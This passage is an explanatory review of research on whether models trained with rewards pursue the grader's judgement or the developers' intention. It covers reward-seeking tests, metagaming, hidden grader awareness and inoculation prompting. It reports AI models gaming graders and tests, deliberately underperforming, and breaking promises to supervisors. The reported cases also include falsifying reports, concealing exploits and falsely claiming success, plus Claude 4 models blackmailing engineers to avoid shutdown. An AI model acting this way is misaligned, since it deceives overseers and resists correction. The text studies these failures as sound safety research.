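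The experiment does not show which signal is more dangerous, because the two versions used different models and the feature analysis covered only the imitators. It does suggest that the starting model's safety training matters more under reinforcement learning than under imitation. OpenAI also used versions of both models without safety training. Under imitation, these became about as misaligned as the ordinary versions, but under reinforcement learning they became much more misaligned. The researchers suspect that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training answers. The formula for the ideal policy would suggest the same, since it multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model.

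Training length complicates comparisons between imitation and reward. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping earlier eliminated the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of task performance. A model trained by imitation and one trained by reward could therefore differ only because one was trained for longer.

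*Conditional misalignment* (2026) isolates one part of the difference between imitation and reward by training models only by imitation and varying who wrote the answers. The training prompts openly asked for the bad behaviour, which was meant to stop it from spreading. When the test repeated that request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had learned from its own bad answers, and about 22% if it had learned from a Qwen model's. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but did not help Qwen3-32B. The source of the answers can clearly affect a model's dispositions, but the effect differs between models.

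### DPO and RLHF at the same distance

DPO, which trains directly on people's choices, is a closer match to RLHF than imitation is, because DPO and RLHF can start from the same comparisons. He et al. ran both on a public dataset of 170,000 human comparisons, starting from the same Qwen model, and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. When the two trained models had the same small KL divergence from the starting model, DPO did better. As its divergence grew, DPO's answers improved and then got worse, even though it kept getting better at predicting which of two existing answers people had chosen. RLHF's answers did not get worse over the range tested.

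This fits the theory that DPO learns only about the answers in its dataset. A model can become better at ranking other models' answers without becoming better at writing its own. But RLHF also went wrong in a wider set of runs. Models trained on a reward model's scores changed so much that they ranked pairs of answers against the human choice more often than with it, even though their rewards were still rising. This suggests that they were partly exploiting the reward model's errors.

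He and colleagues also ran a version of DPO in which the model wrote new answers and the reward model chose between them. With the same reward model and the same source of answers, the results were almost indistinguishable from those of RLHF. Whether the feedback came as choices or scores made little difference. But these tests measured the quality of the answers, not what the models were pursuing.

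### How one value affects the others

Developers train for several values at once, and teaching one may strengthen or weaken another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these side effects for values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. They trained each of four base models on 49 values separately, once with DPO and once by imitation. They then tested each trained model on 66 values, using 11,188 situations in which two values favoured different actions.

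Their score is the fraction of the remaining gap that training closes. If a model acts on a value in 60% of the relevant situations and training on a different value raises this to 80%, the score is 0.5. If training lowers this to 30% instead, the score is −0.5.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. A measure based on the model's activations predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. For each value, the researchers averaged the activations for answers that supported it and subtracted the average for answers that opposed it. Values whose differences pointed in similar directions tended to rise together. Developers who choose values by reading their definitions may therefore miss important interactions.

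The same measure helped to predict how reliably a model would follow several values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values, then tested them in conversations that already contained a planted reply violating those values. Models trained on values with similar activations were more likely to follow them again after the planted reply (a correlation of 0.43).

The study covers both signals, but its results don't show which spreads values more safely. The DPO models were trained on 4,000 existing comparisons per value, while the imitation models were trained on answers to 5,000 synthetic prompts. The DPO models had also already been trained to follow instructions. Any difference between the two groups could come from the data rather than the training signal.

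### Finding out what a run rewarded

A developer may not know which behaviours a reward model is encouraging. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to recover them from checkpoints saved during training. Their method approximates the reward as a weighted combination of objectives in plain language. The raters' scores in the window example were 1.5 for agreement, 1.0 for tactful correction and 0 for blunt correction. If the agreeing answers are also tactful, one such description is

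reward = 1.0 × tact + 0.5 × agreement with the user

The second term would alert the developers to a problem that the average reward hides.

The method builds this list one objective at a time. It finds prompts where the current list predicts the reward worst. A language model then examines how the answers to those prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next and proposes what the list is missing. The method keeps the proposal that most reduces the error, as long as other language models can score answers on it consistently and its score follows a regular trend during training. Chen and colleagues found that such lists captured over 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models. In one safety case, the method showed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected.

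This explains what the reward encouraged and how the answers changed, but not why the model now gives them. The method also needs an explicit reward, so it does not apply directly to a model trained only on examples.

### Claiming to know and failing to recover

Imitation has its own fault when the person writing the examples has information the model lacks. Suppose an expert answers questions about when various factories opened. The expert looks up each date and never writes "I don't know", but the model assigns the correct year a probability of only 20%. To fit the examples, the model must name a year every time, so it learns to give a date even when it is uncertain.

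A reward can discourage guessing. Suppose a correct year scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, naming a year scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so "I don't know" is the better answer. But if a wrong year also scores 0, guessing is again the best policy. Imitation could also prevent guessing if somebody wrote the examples to match what this particular model knows.

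There is little direct evidence. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a Gemma model to correct or withdraw its own false claims. Reinforcement learning used rewards from probes that read the model's activations, while imitation used the data that had trained those probes. In the test that covered both making false claims and dealing with them, reinforcement learning reduced false claims more than three times as much as imitation did. In another version, imitation improved on the original model by 8 percentage points but trailed reinforcement learning by more than 15. This suggests that reward is better at reducing false claims, but not that imitation caused them. The researchers also tried only two learning rates for the combined imitation data, and one made the model unstable.

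Imitation is also weak on long tasks, because an expert's examples seldom show how to recover from a mistake. Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation where every later step is wrong too. It would take about 2 wrong steps on average over 20 steps, and about 37 over 100. A model that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 0.2 and 1. None of the language-model comparisons described here measured this build-up directly, and real models sometimes correct their mistakes.

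The weakness comes from using fixed examples, not from imitation itself. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues showing that learning from the model's own attempts can work better than learning from fixed examples, even when the same expert supplies the guidance. The expert can then show the model what to do in the situations its mistakes create. DeepSeek merged its specialist models in a similar way, by having the merged model learn from answers it had written itself.

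## Do models trained with rewards pursue the grader's judgement or the developer's intention?

Most of those comparisons measured models' performance, which reveals little about what a model is pursuing. A model that pursues the developers' intention and one that pursues the grader's judgement give the same answer whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, as with the question about old glass. Even a test of honesty may not separate them, because a model that pursues the grader's judgement will be honest whenever it expects the test to reward honesty. The two act differently only when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

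Researchers can stage such a disagreement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a random odd number, while seemingly stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model, a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The team comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

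The researchers chose that example for its clarity, and a model's written reasoning is often less informative. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They therefore took some of those actions without mentioning a grader.

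Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They also count a monitor that watches the model after release as a grader. The definition covers both a model that pursues reward for its own sake and a schemer that earns it to protect some later goal, since both act on the same beliefs while somebody is watching. Under this definition, a model can be reward-seeking in programming tasks but not in conversation.

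### Stating the conflict in the prompt

The easiest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to put the belief in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short Python exercises, adding a note that the grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. When they also instructed a model to please one authority above all, it reliably used the style the note attributed to that authority. Without such an instruction, o3 checkpoints tended to use the grader's preferred style, but the late checkpoint did so no more often than the early one, and in many comparisons less often.

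The researchers think the prompt made the measurement unreliable. A capable model can recognise the stated conflict as a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. In one run, GPT-5.5 did this and wrote code in the users' style. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response whatever it was pursuing. These objections are reasonable, but part of the researchers' case against the method is that it didn't show the rise in reward-seeking they expected.

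### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Their alternative is to change the model's beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of blog posts, memos and academic papers that treat a false claim as common knowledge, and the researchers train the model under study to predict this text. In one invented transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks a commitment. The documents describe what somebody prefers but never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the model under study could copy the behaviour.

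The claims concern three choices in Python that have no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a step-by-step loop, put text in single or double quotation marks, and handle errors with a fallback or let them stop the program. The researchers attribute preferences to an OpenAI grader, to users, to OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, to a fictional European Union law.

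Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader would not show whether it is trying to please the grader. If it learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write them, it may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues had this problem in early experiments with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about an EU law that required comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Models responded about equally strongly whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not show which one they were trying to please.

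The contrastive version sets two authorities against each other. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy on the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's judgement. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers usually convert each rate R to log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as 0.4, while a rise from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which keeps the log-odds finite when a model always or never uses a feature.

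A small calculation shows what the gap measures. Suppose the grader's preference moves the log-odds of a comprehension by g in the direction the grader wants, and the users' preference moves them by u. If b is the model's usual leaning, the log-odds are b + g − u in the first copy and b − g + u in the second, so

gap = 2(g − u)

A fixed habit of writing comprehensions cannot produce a gap, because the model's usual leaning cancels out. A model that gives both authorities equal weight also has a gap of zero, however large that weight is. With one-sided documents, a model might treat users as sharing a fraction t of the grader's taste. The gap would then be 2(g + tu), which is positive even when g is zero and the model gives weight only to users.

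### A check on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the method identifies the right authority by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve its authority in a workspace full of conflicting requests and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the model's reasoning in those runs so that serving the authority appeared to be its own aim, and trained the model to imitate the edited runs.

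On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority that the model had learned to please. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in its use of comprehensions. The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three other coding tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-trained version had learned its aim least thoroughly. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, whereas the grader-trained version named the grader 99% of the time. Training still moved the user-trained version's gap towards users on all four tests, so the method got the direction of the change right.

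These versions had learned their aims from a modest number of examples, perhaps only superficially. Redwood Research provided two models for a more independent check. Both had learned during reinforcement learning to edit the tests for a programming task instead of solving it. Averaged over the three other authorities, the gap in comprehensions in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that edited tests, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately thought that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5.

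The documents mentioned no way of cheating. A narrow habit of editing test files would not lead a model to write comprehensions because a grader favours them, so the training seems to have taught a broader tendency to do what the grader favours. The small effect in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret, since a model from another company may not treat an OpenAI grader as its own.

### The trend during o3's training

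The main results come from four checkpoints that OpenAI saved while using reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities. None had received safety training, so the results describe what this stage of training produced, not the released o3.

The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of coding feature, pair of authorities and direction. They then examined the style of the code that the copies wrote on 14 tests. Ten of these tests set a small programming task within an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. The researchers looked only at the code and ignored how the model resolved the conflict.

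The average gap in the grader's favour across the 14 tests grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers estimated the probability that each grader gap had grown at 1.000, to three decimal places. This estimate accounts for the limited number of answers they sampled, but not for variation between training runs.

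The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer exercises from a public coding benchmark. On programming tasks combined with a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing a task. In their test, the model needed a restricted editing tool to complete a programming job. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

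| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which the model could avoid penalties by falsifying a regulatory report, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

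The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught an honest model to lie. The checkpoint became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, but hardly changed when it learned that the leadership does. Its honesty therefore depended on what it expected the grader to reward, and a developer could not count on the model to be honest where no grader is present.

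### Other explanations for the rise

A gap could also grow because later checkpoints are better at remembering and using the documents. The late checkpoint did mention them more often in its reasoning. On the ten tests with an ethical conflict, the share of the longest stretches of reasoning that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The grader gaps still grew, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of those ten tests.

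A run passed the filter even if the model recalled only the grader's preference, and models almost never mentioned any other authority's. In one such run, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader likes single quotation marks, didn't mention that the leadership prefers double ones, and used single ones. When asked directly, the checkpoints could usually state both preferences. The rise may therefore mean that models increasingly recalled the grader's preference first, rather than that they weighed both preferences and chose the grader's. Either would be a problem for developers who want the model to consider their wishes.

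Other explanations fit less well. The trend also appeared when the researchers compared stretches of reasoning of similar length, and when they measured gaps in percentage points instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for every authority. The researchers have not yet tested whether the model simply associates graders with code, which they could do by setting the grader against an authority closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide.

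The researchers also list broader limits. The evidence for a rise comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short and simple tasks. The researchers had to refine the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap in an unfamiliar model might only mean the recipe did not suit it. Fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. Some authority they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does.

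Future models may also notice that somebody has implanted a belief. The researchers searched about 80,000 runs for signs of suspicion and found one case, in which a model wondered whether its information about graders was a "red herring". The search could not detect doubts that a model did not write down.

### Reasoning about graders

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of metagaming in o3's written reasoning during the same stretch of training. Metagaming is reasoning about grading and monitoring, which OpenAI also looks for in GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning must concern feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario, as when a model fixing a program reasons about whether hidden tests will expose a shortcut. It still counts if the model is wrong about the grader or hasn't decided whether it is in training, a test or real use.

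Metagaming became more common during training, in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model identifies a test of its alignment, rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

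The model's reasoning about being evaluated also depended on the incentives. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. It became more likely to reason about being in an evaluation during training. This increase did not occur in a version where a low score would block deployment. If the model had only been developing a habit of mentioning tests, regardless of incentives, the increase would probably have occurred in both versions.

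Models can metagame more without misbehaving more. In a test where models could give a safety board false answers about their interest in power, they reasoned more about reward as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

The study also compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had received safety training. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% in the checkpoint to 58.3% in the released model. In the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%.

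The last result might mean that safety training worked, or that the model learned to stop writing such thoughts down. OpenAI could not yet tell which. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant asked whether safety training removes the drive towards reward or only hides it. The reply was that safety training had "definitely not completely undone" the drive.

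Models rarely metagame in ordinary use, at least in what they write. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a ChatGPT sample. The two samples came from different models, so the rates are not comparable.

### Signs that models do not put into words

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes two ways to find out whether a grader still influences a model that has stopped writing about it. Researchers can inspect the model's internal computation for a condition that depends on oversight, or they can change what the model believes and observe its behaviour. The contrastive tests take the second approach. Anthropic has used the first in several system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

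Anthropic trained a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a separate section on unverbalised grader awareness. The card describes a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

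According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card for Claude Fable 5, about 24% of training episodes in programming environments with a high risk of grader exploitation contained hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model was actively exploiting it. This affected how the model presented its work, for instance through hedging and displays of openness, but not the code. The 24% is not comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8 because it covers only the environments where such behaviour was most likely.

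Anthropic also found that Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a monitor's reading alone, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. However, the lower reward could partly reflect general damage from the intervention, and Anthropic did not test cases where the grader's judgement conflicted with the developers' intention. In their summary of the contrastive tests, Højmark and colleagues accordingly describe the findings from both cards as evidence of grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

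Some behaviour can be recognised without access to a model's internals. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

### Habit or pursuit?

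In August 2026, a critic on an alignment research forum accepted much of this evidence but thought it was incomplete. The critic used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 regularly and almost never saw them cheat. The critic argued that a model that treated every request as a graded test would waste effort searching for answer keys that don't exist, but Sol gave good advice on software design, which has no answer key. The critic's own users would have complained if the advice had been bad.

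The critic attributed most of the odd behaviour in everyday use to habit, which continues even when a model learns that something else would be rewarded more. Fable 5 had verbal mannerisms that probably began as ways to please a grader. A user could convince it that a phrase was irritating, and it could explain accurately why the phrase didn't work, but it would soon use the phrase again. A model trying to please the user, or to please a grader who cared about the user, should have stopped using it.

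The proposed explanation for the rest is that models pursue reward flexibly when a task looks graded and behave quite differently when it does not, much as people drop their exam tactics when they start a job. The critic had noticed that models became fixated on a numerical score and exploited its flaws. When the critic gave them the same criteria as guidance, without the score, they used better judgement. These observations were informal and had no controls.

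One of the researchers behind the contrastive tests replied that the critic had relied too heavily on personal experience, since others often see models cheat during ordinary programming. The researcher added that the tests were designed to show that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The researcher also doubted that good software design is evidence that models carry over skills from graded tasks without the bad behaviour, because developers probably grade design work too, using rubrics that models write.

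That last point weakens the argument from everyday use. If a rubric rewards careful and helpful design advice, a reward-seeker will give it. Another participant suggested that complicated graders are hard to outguess, so serving the user may be the easiest way to score well. Good behaviour in a conversation therefore fits both accounts, as the correct answer about glass did.

The critic answered that the contrastive results were convincing, and that the claim had been about context. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so the two sides differ mainly on how often flexible pursuit occurs outside tests and training.

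The critic also objected that the definition of metagaming depends on what a prompt's author regards as part of the story, which a model can only guess. Reasoning about what a good answer would look like may be metagaming, or it may just be part of trying to do the job well. The researcher agreed that the concept was loose and was willing to consider a better one. This looseness makes the measured rates harder to interpret, but it matters less for the contrastive tests, which do not require anyone to classify a model's reasoning.

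### Observations that would separate them

The competing accounts make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

| What the model has learned | It learns that the grader now rewards something the developers do not want | The same task no longer looks graded | A new way to get a high score appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| To serve the developers' intention | No change | No change | Uses it only if the developers would approve |
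| A set of fixed habits | No change | Little change, if the wording still triggers the habits | Seldom uses it |
| To pursue reward when a task looks graded | Changes if the task looks graded | Stops pursuing reward | Uses it if the task looks graded |
| To pursue reward everywhere | Changes | Continues if it suspects a grader | Uses it |

The contrastive tests supply the first of these observations. The late o3 checkpoint changed its coding style and its honesty to match preferences it had only just learned, which fixed habits cannot explain. But nearly all of those tests involved programming tasks with a definite end, so they cannot show whether o3 would have done the same in an open-ended conversation. The same method could be applied to Fable 5's mannerisms, by using documents to convince the model that graders now penalise one of its favourite phrases while users enjoy it. The model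 would keep using the phrase if it were a habit, and would drop it if it were a strategy for pleasing graders.

Signs of grading are hard to remove on their own, because tasks that look graded also tend to be long ones in which the model works alone. Another participant in the discussion suspected that these conditions, rather than the signs of grading, led models to cheat. This participant had seen models behave well under close supervision but, after hours of unsupervised work, report success when they had disabled some tests and written the expected answers into the code for others. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give models short and long tasks, each with and without a visible score. If models cheated more on both short and long tasks when the score was visible, that would support the critic's account.

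If a model keeps its old behaviour after training on new documents, the result is also ambiguous. The behaviour may be a fixed habit, or the model may not have drawn on the documents while it worked. Højmark and colleagues found that models that could state an implanted belief when asked did not always use it in complicated tasks. Researchers would need to confirm that the belief was influencing the model at the time, perhaps by reading its activations, before concluding that it was not pursuing the grader's judgement.

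## Can training be changed so that the intended motive is the one selected?

The late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought a grader would reward. Developers who want a model to be honest for better reasons can change the reward, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, shows that a sentence in the prompt can also change what a model learns from being rewarded. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also did things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to share their developers' aims. In other runs, the researchers told the model during training that such shortcuts were acceptable. Those models still cheated, but their wider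 misbehaviour was 75–90% lower, according to the summary in *Conditional misalignment*. The grader rewarded cheating in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine how the models behaved.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with a Llama model and 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions described such tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

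The researchers then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. In the other two, the model could blackmail someone to block the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI, or frame a human colleague to get its own trading programme expanded. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to. When the training prompt described reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case", models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

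The result does not hold for every model. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such prompts. How far misbehaviour spreads also varies. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating, and it did not become generally malicious, though its "toxic persona" feature became more active.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

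Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. Two groups introduced it in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

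Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so the optimiser has less to change. When a model is trained by imitation, the push on an answer's log-odds is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose the model would use Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. Then 1 − p is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so the instruction makes the push towards Spanish about a twentieth as strong. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them from training.

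The meaning of an inoculation instruction affects whether it works. Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations could inoculate the model only after it had learned them. In training on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors prevented broad misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them failed to do so.

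*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to sycophancy. In each training example, a user proposed a correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the model praised the user and agreed. A model could match these examples either by agreeing because the user is right or by always agreeing. Ordinary training made a small Gemma model more likely to accept wrong solutions. Most prompts asserting that the user was correct reduced this effect, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The wording could matter a great deal, since changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

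Wichers and colleagues also found that the instructions that best elicited a behaviour before training were usually the best at inoculating against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. This fits the idea that inoculation works by reducing surprise. But reduced surprise at the start of training cannot explain a fifth case, in which several instructions worked well as inoculation even though none of those tested made a Qwen base model cheat before training.

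It also does not easily explain Anthropic's result, since those models learned to cheat anyway. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that pretraining links cheating with bad character, so rewarding a model for cheating makes it more like the characters who cheat. If the developers asked for the shortcut, taking it is no longer a sign of bad character. Tan and colleagues likewise found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the broad misalignment from insecure code, though the model still wrote insecure code.

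### Triggers that bring the behaviour back

A model can learn to misbehave only when given a prompt like the inoculation prompt. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4.1 models that had been trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. They seemed well behaved without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt told them to be truth-seeking or honest, and the original model did not.

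In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all written in an unusual format. When a question used that format, a model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with that prompt. They also did so at a substantial rate when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

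A developer who does not know these triggers is unlikely to find them by guessing. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial remedy. In Qwen models, the prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour tended to produce internal states similar to those during inoculated training. Similarity between these states predicted revival better than similarity between the texts did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours.

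Giving the training context a distinctive label does not prevent the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word for a quarantined environment in its inoculation prompts. On one set of tests, misalignment was 0.21 under the default prompt, 0.51 under a prompt about quarantine and 0.38 under one about a sandbox. Negated versions of the inoculation prompt often triggered the behaviour too.

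These failures come mostly from training by imitation. Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training Claude, but applies it during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and reasons before it acts. Learning from its own answers reduces the problem in some models, and reasoning also seems to help. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to imitate deliberately false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 18.4% of its answers to unrelated questions. This fell to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning that explained why the answers were false. No one has yet tested thoroughly for hidden triggers after full reinforcement learning.

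Ordinary safety training can also remove misalignment in some settings but leave much of it in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat and trained them further on human preferences in chat. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

### Does permission to cheat change the motive?

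In the earlier example of the coding agent, faulty tests in five of 100 tasks multiplied the odds in favour of reward-seeking by 148 at β = 100. Now suppose the developers state in the prompt that the only goal is to pass the tests. An agent that follows their wishes then also writes the incorrect code needed to pass the faulty tests. It passes all 100 tasks and earns the same reward as the reward-seeker, so the factor falls from 148 to 1.

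With inoculation, training no longer selects against the intended motive, but it does not select for it either. It therefore does not correct a model that was already seeking reward. Inoculation also makes cheating more common during training, so the model gets more practice at it.

In Jose and Stastny's tests, the permission had to be in the prompt. They tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and judged its own cheating more kindly. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

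Documents could shape later learning when they did not have to overcome an existing association. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. Once it had learned to cheat, it gave such justifications far more often when answering ethical questions. They suggest that a few hundred million words or word-pieces can add a link between two ideas but cannot undo one that pretraining has built from vastly more text. They used one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed collection of documents might work. Still, their result shows that a model can pass every behavioural test they tried for sincere belief without that belief controlling what it learns next.

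### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also teach a model written principles and the reasons for them. Anthropic's constitution plays a crucial role in training, according to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, adds that OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

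The best evidence that reasons help comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked on a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime:

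| Training examples | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| The model faces a similar temptation and does not give in | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

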